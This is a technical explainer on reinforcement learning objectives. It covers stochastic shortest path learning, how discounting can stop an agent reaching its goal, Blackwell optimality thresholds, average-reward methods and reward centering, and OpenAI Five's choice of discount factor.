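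With a discount factor, the problem has a best answer. The value of demanding u becomes u/(1 − γ(1 − u²)), which is highest when u² = (1 − γ)/γ. For γ = 0.99 the best demand is about 0.10, worth 5.03. For γ = 0.9999 it is about 0.01, worth 50. The undiscounted problem has no best demand, so γ alone determines how much the blackmailer asks for.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give a milder version in which the chance of ending is u instead of u². Every fixed demand then has an expected total of 1. But every number from 1 upwards again solves the Bellman equation, because a tiny demand postpones the end with almost no loss, much as the free loop did.

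### Learning without a model

So far the agent has known the transition probabilities. An agent that has to learn them also risks following a policy that looks proper under its current estimates but never reaches the terminal state.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) measures a learner by its regret, which is its actual total cost over K episodes minus the expected total cost of the best proper policy. If a single episode never ends, the regret is infinite. With S states, A actions, costs between 0 and 1, and an optimal expected cost of at most B from any state, the paper's algorithm has a regret of at most about B·S·√(AK), ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do better than about B·√(SAK) in the worst case. Both bounds grow with the square root of K, so the corresponding bounds on average excess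 cost per episode halve when the number of episodes quadruples.

The algorithms are optimistic, meaning that they plan with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data reasonably well. In the first of the two main algorithms, those probabilities always include some chance of reaching the goal directly, so every policy is proper in the optimistic model. The chosen policy may still be improper in reality, so the learner makes a new plan whenever it reaches a state where it hasn't tried the planned action often enough.

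In the proof, "often enough" means a very large number of tries. For ten states, B = 10 and a minimum cost of 0.1 per step, the formula gives half a billion tries of each action in each state, before a further logarithmic factor. Figures like this come from worst-case proofs and are a poor guide to how quickly a learner improves in practice.

If some costs are zero, Cohen and colleagues raise every cost to at least a small ε, much as Bertsekas and Yu do. This raises the best proper policy's cost in each episode by at most ε times its expected duration. They make ε smaller as the number of episodes grows to limit the added cost.

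Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, explain why learning is harder without a discount factor. They study an agent that can query a simulator for any state and action. In a discounted problem, the effective horizon is known in advance and limits how far errors in the estimated probabilities can accumulate. Without a discount, the best available substitute is a policy's highest expected cost divided by the smallest cost per step, which bounds how long the policy is expected to run. The agent doesn't know this ratio at the start.

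If the highest expected cost is 10 and the smallest cost is 0.1, the bound is 100 steps. Tarbouriech and colleagues can then guarantee that a policy that is proper in the estimated model is also proper in the real one, if the estimated probabilities for each state and action are off by no more than 0.02 in total. Their algorithm guesses the highest expected cost, collects enough samples for that guess, and doubles it if it is too low. When some costs are zero, they restrict the search to policies whose expected duration is within a chosen multiple of the shortest possible.

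The 2020 bounds left a gap of √S, a factor of 10 for a task with 100 states. Later optimistic algorithms closed this gap, and *OPSRL-SSP* (Xu, Wei and Chen, 2026) closed it for posterior sampling, which plans with randomly drawn models that fit the data. The agent draws several candidate sets of probabilities for every state and action and uses the most favourable. It also adds an imaginary state that is better than any real one. The agent tries actions it has rarely taken because they seem likely to lead to this state. In tests on random problems and small grids, the method was competitive with the best existing algorithms.

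All of these algorithms estimate the transition probabilities. *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Guin and Bhatnagar, 2025) instead presents algorithms that learn values and a policy directly from experience, with no discount factor. They use one set of numbers, called the critic, to estimate the expected cost from each state, and another, called the actor, to control how likely the agent is to choose each action. One version updates the critic faster than the actor, and the other does the reverse. Guin and Bhatnagar prove that both versions converge with probability one to costs within any chosen margin of the optimum, if the limits on the actor's numbers are wide enough.

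The proof assumes that every policy is proper, and it weights each state by the longest expected duration from that state, as in the contraction argument above. The pursuit on the ring does not meet this assumption, although Guin and Bhatnagar say the result can be extended to the 1991 conditions. Researchers had already proved convergence under those conditions for Q-learning, an older method that learns a value for each action. Unlike the regret bounds, these guarantees do not limit how long learning takes or how much cost accumulates during it.

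## A corridor where discounting makes the agent miss its goal

The goal tasks in the previous section have finite totals without a discount factor. Reinforcement learning practitioners commonly use one anyway, but it can prevent the agent from ever reaching its goal.

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot has to reach position 5 in a corridor with positions 0 to 5. Each move takes the robot one position left or right, and a move made at position x costs x + 1. Moving left at position 0 leaves it in place and still costs 1. Once the robot reaches position 5, it can stop and incur no further cost.

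Walking straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever, so its undiscounted cost is infinite and walking is correctly ranked first. With a discount factor γ, staying costs only 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 10, compared with 11.43 for walking, so the robot minimises its discounted cost by staying at 0 forever.

### Where the preference switches

Staying is cheaper when

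1/(1 − γ) < 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives

1 < 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ − 5γ⁵.

Subtract 1 from both sides and divide by γ, and the condition becomes

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ > 5γ⁴.

Dividing both sides of the equation by γ⁴ gives 1/γ⁴ + 1/γ³ + 1/γ² + 1/γ = 5. The left side falls steadily as γ rises, so the two sides are equal at only one value, γ ≈ 0.916. The robot stays where it is if γ is below this value and walks if γ is above it. At γ = 0.95, for example, the total discounted penalty is 20 for staying and 13.1 for walking.

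At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps, twice the length of the walk, so the goal is close enough for the robot to take into account. The robot stays at position 0 because discounting reduces the infinite cost of staying there to 10, which is less than the cost of walking to the goal. A robot that starts at position 1 turns back, because retreating to 0 costs 11 and going on costs 11.6. From position 2 onwards, the robot walks to the goal.

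The example depends on penalties that rise along the way. If the robot received the same penalty c at every step, whether it walked or stayed, walking n steps to the goal would give a total discounted penalty of c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). Staying forever would give c/(1 − γ), which is larger for any γ between 0 and 1, so the robot would walk.

### The case for termination

Georgiev and colleagues also prove a general result for tasks without randomness. If one policy reaches the goal and another loops forever without reaching it, there are positive costs and a discount factor for which the best discounted policy never reaches the goal. If one lap takes N steps and has a discounted cost of c, looping forever has a discounted cost of c/(1 − γ^N). Because this total is finite, the costs can be chosen so that every route to the goal has a higher one.

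Since the proposition allows any choice of costs, it doesn't show that such failures are common. But the corridor shows that no single γ is safe for every task. If the last move costs 94 instead of 5, a robot with γ = 0.99 stays at 0. If it costs 1,000, a robot with γ = 0.999 also stays at 0.

Georgiev and colleagues argue that a robot's costs should be physical quantities such as time, energy or money, which they call "truecost", and that designers shouldn't tune these costs to get the behavior they want. They accept that discounting may suit financial markets, but for a robot, a unit of energy counts the same whether it is spent now or later. Instead of discounting, they recommend a termination action at the goal, which serves the same purpose as a terminal state.

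Discounting has been compared to the potential function, an older heuristic in motion planning that acts like an artificial force field pulling a robot towards its goal. A robot guided this way can get stuck in a dip in the function before it reaches the goal.

Learning can also work without a discount factor. In one maze, a robot that chose 90% of its moves at random learned the exact cost of reaching the goal from every square in all 100 runs, taking about 0.6 seconds per run. When 1% of its moves went astray, none of the reported settings for that maze produced exact costs for every square, although the robot usually still found a good route. Learning from random outcomes therefore remains difficult without a discount factor.

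### Choosing a larger discount factor

Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that choosing γ carefully could prevent the failure. In the original corridor, any γ above 0.916 is close enough to 1 to do so.

Suppose a task has no randomness, the lowest-cost route to the goal has a total cost of C, and every step before the goal costs at least c. A policy that never arrives has a discounted cost of at least c/(1 − γ), and the lowest-cost route has a discounted cost of at most C. The robot is therefore guaranteed to reach the goal if c/(1 − γ) is greater than C, which means that its effective horizon is longer than C/c steps. In the corridor, C/c is 15, so a γ above 0.933 is enough.

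Applying this condition requires a rough estimate of C, and it guarantees only that the robot reaches the goal. Suppose one route to the goal is a single move that costs 10, and another has four moves that cost 1 each and a fifth that costs 7. With γ = 0.95, the robot prefers the second route because its discounted cost is 9.4, even though its undiscounted cost is 11. It takes the single-move route only if γ is above about 0.969. If moves have random outcomes, the condition has to be stricter, because the robot may accept a small chance of never reaching the goal.

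### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one such policy. In the corridor, the Blackwell optimal policy is to walk to the goal from every position.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the main steps of a proof. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear equations, one per state, with γ in their coefficients. Solving them gives each value as a rational function of γ, meaning one polynomial divided by another. The difference between the values of two policies is also a rational function. In the corridor, the cost of walking minus the cost of staying is

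(γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ − 5γ⁵)/(1 − γ).

The difference between two policies' values from a given state is a rational function of γ, which is zero only where its numerator is zero. The numerator is a polynomial, so it has finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere. The two policies therefore have equal values either at every γ or at only finitely many, and in the second case the same policy stays better between one such γ and the next.

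A finite MDP has finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state. The corridor has 32, since the agent has two possible moves at each of five positions. Across all starting states, the ranking of policies by value changes at only finitely many discount factors below 1. Between the largest of these and 1, the ranking stays the same, so a policy that is optimal at one γ in that range is optimal at all of them.

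The proof works only for a finite number of policies. In the blackmailer's problem from the previous section, the best demand keeps shrinking as γ approaches 1. No demand is best for every γ close to 1, so no Blackwell optimal policy exists.

As γ rises, the best policy can alternate between the same two policies many times. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct a problem with six states in which the best policy changes at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and they show how to do the same for any even number of chosen discount factors. Raising γ until the policy seems to stop changing is not a reliable test, because the policy may change again closer to 1.

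### The Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik introduced the Blackwell discount factor, the smallest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. In the corridor it is 0.916.

It can be larger than the point from which one particular Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. In one of their examples, an agent chooses once between three actions with these values:

- The first is worth 1 at every γ.
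- The second is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- The third is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

The second action is better than the first only between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2. The third is worth less than 1 except at γ = 3/4, where it ties with the first. The first action is therefore optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But someone who solves the problem at γ = 3/4 might get the third action, which isn't Blackwell optimal, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4.

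Finding the exact factor by comparing all policies is impractical in a large problem, so Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a bound from a few facts about its size. They assume that all probabilities and rewards are fractions with a common denominator m, and that no numerator of a reward is larger than r in size. If the problem has n states, the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

η = 1/(2·N^(N/2+2)·(L + 1)^N), with N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n·r·m^(2n)·4ⁿ.

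The proof turns the condition that two policies have equal values into a polynomial equation in γ with integer coefficients. This polynomial always has a root at 1, and any discount factor at which the policies' ranking reverses is also a root. A 1979 theorem limits how close two different roots can be, given the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients.

For the corridor, n = 6, r = 5 and m = 1, so N = 11 and L = 245,760. This makes η about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸, and the guaranteed γ begins with 67 nines after the decimal point. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits and would round it to 1. The bound is so extreme because it has to cover every problem with the same n, r and m, and the theorem covers every polynomial of that degree and size.

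### Sharper bounds

*Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) improved the result by using better estimates of the coefficients and stronger theorems about roots. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improved it again. Both papers cover games in which two players take turns, and an MDP is the special case with one player.

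Applied to the corridor, the bounds give:

| Source | Safe if γ is above | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.916 | 12 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 0.9986 | 701 |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 0.999991 | 110,880 |
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁶⁷ |

Much of the latest improvement comes from comparing only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because a policy is optimal if no change in a single state improves it. Allamigeon and colleagues also replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. The corridor's condition for a tie, 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ = 5γ⁴, then becomes

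ρ⁴ + 5ρ³ + 10ρ² + 10ρ − 1 = 0.

If ρ is below 1/20, the first four terms add up to less than 1, so they can't cancel the −1. Staying and walking therefore can't tie at any γ above 1/(1 + 1/20) ≈ 0.952.

The general bound uses the same idea but doesn't require the polynomial itself. If rewards are whole numbers of size at most W and the probabilities have the common denominator M, no coefficient is larger than 2W·M^(n−1) times a binomial coefficient. For six states, that binomial coefficient is 35. The corridor has W = 5 and M = 1, so the limit is 2 × 5 × 35 = 350. This means ρ can't be below 1/700 at a tie, so any γ above 700/701 is safe.

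### Problems that need a γ extremely close to 1

Better proofs can't always lower the threshold. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent can stay in its starting state for a reward of 0 or try to reach a better state. In a six-state version, each attempt gives a reward of −1 and works only if five steps in a row succeed, each with probability 1/10. Any failure sends the agent back to the start. After a successful attempt, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

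An attempt succeeds with probability 1/100,000, and success is worth γ⁵/(1 − γ) at the point when the agent gives up reward to try. An agent with γ below about 0.99999 therefore never tries, while an agent with a higher γ keeps trying and is certain to succeed eventually. With eleven states, the chance of success falls to one in ten billion, so the agent tries only if its effective horizon is at least about ten billion steps.

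Thresholds close to 1 also arise when two options are almost equally good. If an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.001 one step later, it waits only if γ is above 0.999. Because rewards can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, the bounds have to limit how finely the numbers can vary. A wrong choice here loses the agent only 0.001 of reward, whereas an agent that never makes an attempt in the previous example gives up a reward of 1 per step forever.

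### What a safe discount factor costs

A γ guaranteed to be safe may be too close to 1 for practical computation. Value iteration slows down roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, and Gaubert and colleagues note that guarantees for methods that learn from samples grow with the cube of that horizon. Raising γ from 0.916 to 0.9986 in the corridor makes the effective horizon about 59 times as long, which multiplies the cubic guarantee by about 200,000. Gaubert and colleagues acknowledge that their own bounds are still very close to 1.

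A smaller γ may make the agent stop pursuing its goal, or choose a faster policy that succeeds less often. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) study the second risk in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, where they use discounting to shorten a language model's reasoning.

If the transition probabilities are known exactly, linear programming avoids part of the problem, because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ down, which grows much more slowly than 1/(1 − γ). Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to show that an algorithm can find a Blackwell optimal policy in polynomial time for any finite MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are rational numbers. This guarantee is theoretical and requires exact probabilities, which a robot that learns by trial and error doesn't have.

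Policy iteration can take exponential time in the worst case unless γ is fixed, and *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this can happen even without randomness. The paper also cites Post and Ye's method for deterministic problems, which has a polynomial time bound that doesn't depend on γ, so γ can be as close to 1 as necessary. Worst cases may also be rare. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives algorithms whose average running time is polynomial when a problem's numbers are changed slightly at random.

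Another approach avoids choosing γ by leaving it as a symbol and comparing the policies' costs when γ is near 1. In the corridor, staying costs 1/(1 − γ), and walking costs 15 − 40(1 − γ) plus terms in higher powers of 1 − γ. The algorithm first compares the coefficients of 1/(1 − γ), which are the long-run average costs per step. Walking is better because its coefficient is 0, while that of staying is 1. If two policies tie, the algorithm compares the next coefficient, which is the undiscounted total cost for policies that reach the goal.

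With n states, at most n coefficients are needed to find a Blackwell optimal policy. Allamigeon and colleagues show that in deterministic problems with rewards of limited size, the number needed grows only in proportion to √n. In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation of the older algorithms of this kind. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan published another, based on rational functions, in 2025.

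## A task that never ends: average reward instead of a total

The agent can also aim to maximize the first coefficient in that comparison, the long-run average reward per step. This goal suits a continuing task, which has no natural end. Sutton and Barto's standard example is a queue for ten servers. At each step a customer reaches the front and offers to pay 1, 2, 4 or 8, with equal probability, and the agent accepts or rejects. Rejected customers leave. A busy server becomes free with probability 0.06 per step, so each accepted customer occupies one for about 17 steps on average. When few servers are free, the agent may do better to turn away a customer who offers 1, in case the next one offers 8.

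A version with one server is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a busy server becomes free with probability 0.1 per step. If the agent accepts only offers of 8, it waits an average of 4 steps for one, and the server then stays busy for an average of 10. The agent therefore earns 8 every 14 steps on average, or 0.571 per step. If it also accepts offers of 4, it earns an average of 6 every 12 steps, or 0.5 per step.

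### Average reward and relative value

The average reward of a policy, written r̄, is its expected total over the first n steps divided by n, in the limit as n grows. Its size never exceeds R_max, so it stays finite without a discount factor or a terminal state.

The average doesn't tell the agent what to do in a particular state. For that it needs the relative value h(s), which is the expected sum of all future differences between the reward and r̄, starting from s. It measures how much more than the average the agent collects because it starts there. Under a fixed policy, relative values satisfy

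h(s) = r(s, a) − r̄ + Σ P(s, a, s′)·h(s′).

This is the Bellman equation with γ removed and r̄ subtracted from the reward. For the best policy, it becomes

h(s) + r̄ = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′)·h(s′) ].

For the single server, let h(free) and h(busy) be the relative values before the agent sees the next offer. If it accepts only offers of 8, then

h(busy) = −r̄ + 0.1h(free) + 0.9h(busy)
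h(free) = ¼ × 8 − r̄ + ¼h(busy) + ¾h(free).

The first equation gives h(free) − h(busy) = 10r̄, and the second then gives r̄ = 0.571. A free server is therefore worth 5.71 more than a busy one, which is what the agent gives up when it accepts a customer. Only an offer of 8 exceeds that loss, so the best policy is to accept 8s and reject 4s.

The equations determine only the difference between the two relative values, because they still hold if the same number is added to both. The definition of relative value as a sum determines the values themselves, because it makes their average zero when each state is weighted by the fraction of time the agent spends in it. The server is free two sevenths of the time, which gives h(free) = 4.08 and h(busy) = −1.63.

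### How discounted values split in two

Write each reward as r̄ plus its difference from r̄. In the discounted return, the r̄ terms add up to r̄/(1 − γ). What remains is a discounted sum of the differences, and this approaches h(s) as γ approaches 1. So for small 1 − γ,

V(s) ≈ r̄/(1 − γ) + h(s).

At γ = 0.99, this gives 61.22 for a free server and 55.51 for a busy one. The exact discounted values are 61.15 and 55.54.

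*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) traces the result to Blackwell's 1962 paper and illustrates it with a loop of three states, A, B and C. The agent gets a reward of 3 for leaving A and nothing for the other two moves, so the average reward per step, r̄, is 1.

| State | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.99, minus r̄/(1 − γ) | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
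| A | 11.07 | 101.01 | 1.01 | 1 |
| B | 8.97 | 98.99 | −1.01 | −1 |
| C | 9.96 | 99.99 | −0.01 | 0 |

Because this process repeats exactly, the running total of the differences never converges. Starting from A, it goes 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and so on. The relative value of A is the average of these running totals, which is 1.

### What the average leaves out

Any finite stretch of good or bad rewards leaves the long-run average unchanged. Suppose a machine yields a reward of 0 per step while it warms up and 1 per step afterwards. One policy warms it up in 10 steps and another takes 1,000, but both have a long-run average reward of 1.

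Relative value breaks the tie in favor of the first policy. Each warm-up step earns 1 less than the average, so the cold machine has a relative value of −10 under the first policy and −1,000 under the second. This comparison makes sense only between policies with the same average. We must also calculate the relative values by summing the differences between each reward and the average, because the Bellman equation still holds if we add the same constant to all of a policy's relative values.

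Some ties remain even then. For example, a single reward of 1 followed by nothing has the same average and relative value whether it arrives now or at the next step. Dewanto and Gallagher note that average-reward methods can break such ties with Veinott's finer criteria, which correspond to the later coefficients in the previous section's comparison.

Discounting distinguishes the two warm-up policies. With γ = 0.99, the faster one has a value of 90.4 from a cold start and the slower one about 0.004. *Policy Gradient for Continuing Tasks in Non-stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses a similar example to defend discounting.

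### When one average is enough

So far r̄ has been a single number, the same from every starting state. That requires an assumption about how the states connect.

In a unichain problem, every policy eventually settles into one group of states that it keeps revisiting, wherever it starts, so each policy has a single average reward. A communicating problem requires only that, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second.

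Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in one room and 2 per step in another, with a door between them. The problem is communicating but not unichain, because an agent that never uses the door averages 1 or 2 depending on where it starts. The best policy still averages 2 from either room. If the door opens only from the better room, the best average depends on the starting room, and a solution needs a separate average for each state. Researchers call such problems multichain. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) and *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) both develop learning methods for them.

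An agent that learns by trial and error also needs to be able to recover from its mistakes. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of the one-legged Hopper, which can't get up after a fall. No algorithm can guarantee good performance on this task unless something resets the robot. The paper's experiments without resets use tasks where the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states it may leave and never return to.

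An agent may not find a way back even when one exists. With one learning algorithm, a simulated humanoid spent long periods stuck in a low position, although it could in principle have stood up. Performance improved considerably when the simulator occasionally moved the robot back to its starting position.

### Does discounting belong in an endless task?

Sutton and Barto argue that γ plays no part in defining a continuing task once the agent has to approximate. Suppose we score a policy by averaging its discounted values over the states it visits, in proportion to the time it spends in each. If the first state follows these proportions, so does every later state, and the expected reward is r̄ at every step. The score is therefore

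r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ).

Every γ gives the same ranking of policies, even γ = 0.

It doesn't follow that a discounted algorithm maximises average reward. At γ = 0.8, the single server shows how the two can disagree:

| Offers accepted | Value when free | Value when busy | Share of time busy | Value averaged over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 only | 5.83 | 1.67 | 71% | 2.86 |
| 4 and 8 | 6.18 | 1.76 | 83% | 2.50 |

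Accepting both offers has the higher value in each state, so a discounted algorithm chooses it. But it keeps the agent in the worse state for more time, which lowers its average reward. An algorithm that compares actions state by state doesn't account for this.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, make the stronger claim that the usual definition of an optimal policy may not identify a best policy among those a neural network with limited capacity can represent. The definition requires a policy's discounted value to be at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state, but the network may be unable to represent it.

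For example, suppose a network can't tell states X and Y apart and has to take the same action in both. Action a earns 1 in X and nothing in Y, and action b earns nothing in X and 1 in Y. Whatever the agent does, the next state is X with probability 0.55. At γ = 0.9, always taking a is better from X (5.95 against 4.05), but always taking b is better from Y (5.05 against 4.95), so neither policy is better in both states. Average reward gives each policy one number, 0.55 for a and 0.45 for b, so they can always be compared. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) trains its simulated price-setting agents on average reward for this reason.

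One reply is to fix a distribution of starting states and maximise the expected discounted return from there, which also gives every policy one number. In the example, a is better if the agent starts in X or Y with equal probability, and b is better if it always starts in Y. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much importance to the early part of an endless life, since the agent may never return to its starting states. They accept that other fixed weightings could be useful in some applications, but regard them as an extension of the original problem. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021) develops an algorithm for one such family of objectives, in which the weights depend on the states visited by the policy that collected the data.

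The reply seems to answer the formal objection, because discounting with a fixed start distribution is a proper optimisation problem. The title of the 2019 paper overstates the case. The remaining disagreement is about what the designer wants. Someone who runs a server farm for years probably cares about the long-run rate, while a start-up that might run out of money could reasonably put more weight on its first months.

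Another reply is to raise γ. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) notes that 1 − γ times the discounted objective approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1, so the choice of starting states stops mattering. But how high γ must be depends on the task, as in the corridor example. According to *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), the effective horizon has to exceed the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect where the process is. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

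The expansion helps explain the instability. At γ = 0.999, the single server's discounted values are around 571, but rejecting an offer of 4 is better than accepting it by only about 1.7. A network whose estimates for the two actions are off by 1% in opposite directions can easily choose the wrong one. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) likewise predicts that discounted methods work best when the gaps between actions are large.

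### Subtracting the average

Reward centering keeps the discount factor and removes the large constant r̄/(1 − γ). The agent estimates its average reward, R̄, and subtracts it from every reward before learning from it. After a step from s to s′ with reward R, it computes the error

δ = R − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

and moves both V(s) and R̄ by a small multiple of δ.

A running average of past rewards is a simpler way to estimate R̄, but it reflects the average reward of the policy that collected the data, which is often not the policy the agent is learning about. In one of Naik and colleagues' tests, the policy being learned about averaged a reward of 0.25 per step, while the policy collecting the data averaged about 0.5. An error of 0.25 in R̄ shifts every value by 0.25/(1 − γ), which is 25 at γ = 0.99. Updating R̄ with δ largely avoided this error.

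Naik and colleagues tested centering on Sutton and Barto's queue with Q-learning. At γ = 0.99, the learned values were around 268 without centering and 0.42 with it. At γ = 0.999, they were 1,434 and 0.51. The 268 suggests an average reward of about 2.7, so the correct values at γ = 0.999 are probably near 2,700, and ordinary Q-learning had reached only about half that by the end of training. It performed worse at large γ, while the centered version matched or beat it at every γ tested. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all the rewards also changed how quickly ordinary Q-learning improved, but made little difference to the centered version.

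Wan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 21 larger tasks, 15 with simulated robots and six with Atari games. Without centering, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 especially hurt performance on a task with a walking humanoid that the simulator reset after each fall. The four algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage over random behaviour. Adding 100 to every reward, which shouldn't matter in a continuing task, left three of the four worse than random.

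Centering improved the four algorithms' results on the robot tasks by averages of 9%, 22%, 51% and 158%. The last figure comes almost entirely from one swimming task, where the gain was over 2,000%, while the other 14 tasks averaged about 7%. On the Atari games, the standard algorithm DQN gained 11% on average. Large discount factors still hurt performance on these tasks, though much less than before, so centering doesn't remove the need to choose γ carefully.

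The method doesn't work for tasks that end. If an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, subtracting the average makes every reward zero, and the agent no longer gains anything by reaching the goal sooner. Adding a constant to the rewards caused the same problem in the grid with two exits.

### Learning without a discount factor

Other recent methods drop γ altogether and so lose the contraction argument, because an update without γ preserves any error that all states share. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that an early analysis avoided this problem by assumption, and that the values from some later methods can settle at different levels on different runs. It proposes an algorithm that uses two independent copies of the process at each update, and gives a bound on the algorithm's error after a finite number of samples. It also proposes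 a variant that needs only one copy.

*Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) concerns how much data the agent needs. If the number of samples grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, halving the error takes four times as many samples. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (2026) addresses agents that must find a good policy in one run, without restarts.

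Average reward is also a natural goal for exploration. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) gives an agent more reward for visiting states it visits less often, so that it spreads its time widely. A discount factor would make the agent neglect states beyond its effective horizon.

If actions take different amounts of time, the agent should maximise reward per unit of time, and averaging the rates of individual actions gives the wrong answer. An agent that earns 10 in one hour and then 10 in the next ten hours has hourly rates of 10 and 1. The ordinary mean of these rates is 5.5, but the agent has earned 20 in 11 hours, or 1.82 per hour, which is the harmonic mean of the two rates. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified harmonic mean to estimate the rate correctly even when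 rewards and durations change over time.

### Restarting a task forever

A designer can turn a task that ends into a continuing one by sending the agent back to the start each time, but this can change what the agent does. Wan and colleagues trained simulated robots both ways. In one version, only rewards up to the next fall counted. In the other, the robot received a penalty of 10 for each fall and continued from its starting position.

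With one of the algorithms, the humanoid trained on the continuing version fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 times for the other humanoid. It also received more reward, 8.0 per step against 6.2, because it moved more aggressively. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the falls from 215 to about 2, with almost no loss of other reward.

Georgiev and colleagues work out when the best plan for a goal task without randomness stays the best after the task is made to restart endlessly. Each time the robot reaches the goal, it receives a bonus B and returns to the start, and it minimises its average cost per step. If a lap takes S steps, including the return, and the route has a total cost of L, the average is (L − B)/S.

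Suppose the cheapest route costs 10 and a lap takes 10 steps. A shorter route costs 14 and a lap takes 5 steps. The robot can also circle somewhere else forever at a cost of 0.5 per step. If the task ended at the goal, the cheapest route would be best. With restarts, the answer depends on the bonus:

- If B is below 5, the robot circles and never reaches the goal.
- If B is between 5 and 18, it takes the cheapest route.
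- If B is above 18, it takes the shorter route, because it can collect the bonus more often.

The limits come from setting two averages equal. For the upper limit, (10 − B)/10 = (14 − B)/5 gives B = 18. A small bonus can also favour a route with more steps and a larger total penalty, because extra steps with small penalties lower the average. In the earlier choice between a single move with a penalty of 10 and five moves with a total penalty of 11, the laps take 2 and 6 steps, and the robot takes the single move only if B is at least 9.5.

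In general, the one-off plan remains optimal exactly when B lies within such a range. If no step has a negative cost, a bonus equal to the cost of the lowest-cost route is always in the range, because the best lap then has a net cost of zero and no other lap or loop can have a lower one. The designer has to know that lowest cost in advance, although in the first example any estimate between 5 and 18 would work.

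## OpenAI Five: choosing a discount factor for a 45-minute game

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five players. A match ends when one team destroys the main building in the other team's base, which takes about 45 minutes on average. The total reward is therefore finite even without discounting (γ = 1). OpenAI still discounted rewards when it trained OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that beat the world champions in April 2019.

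The game runs at 30 frames per second and the networks act on every fourth frame, so a step lasts 0.133 seconds and a 45-minute game takes about 20,000 steps. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training an early version, which lengthened the half-life from 346 steps (46 seconds) to 2,310 steps (just over five minutes). The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI used, was half a second.

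Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the ten-month training run that produced the winning version. They expressed the effective horizon in game time, as 0.133/(1 − γ) seconds, and raised it from 60 to 840 seconds.

| Training run | γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 20,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, start | 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | below 10⁻¹⁷ |
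| Early version, end | 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.25% |
| Ten-month run, start | 0.9978 | 60 seconds | 42 seconds | below 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Ten-month run, end | 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 4.2% |

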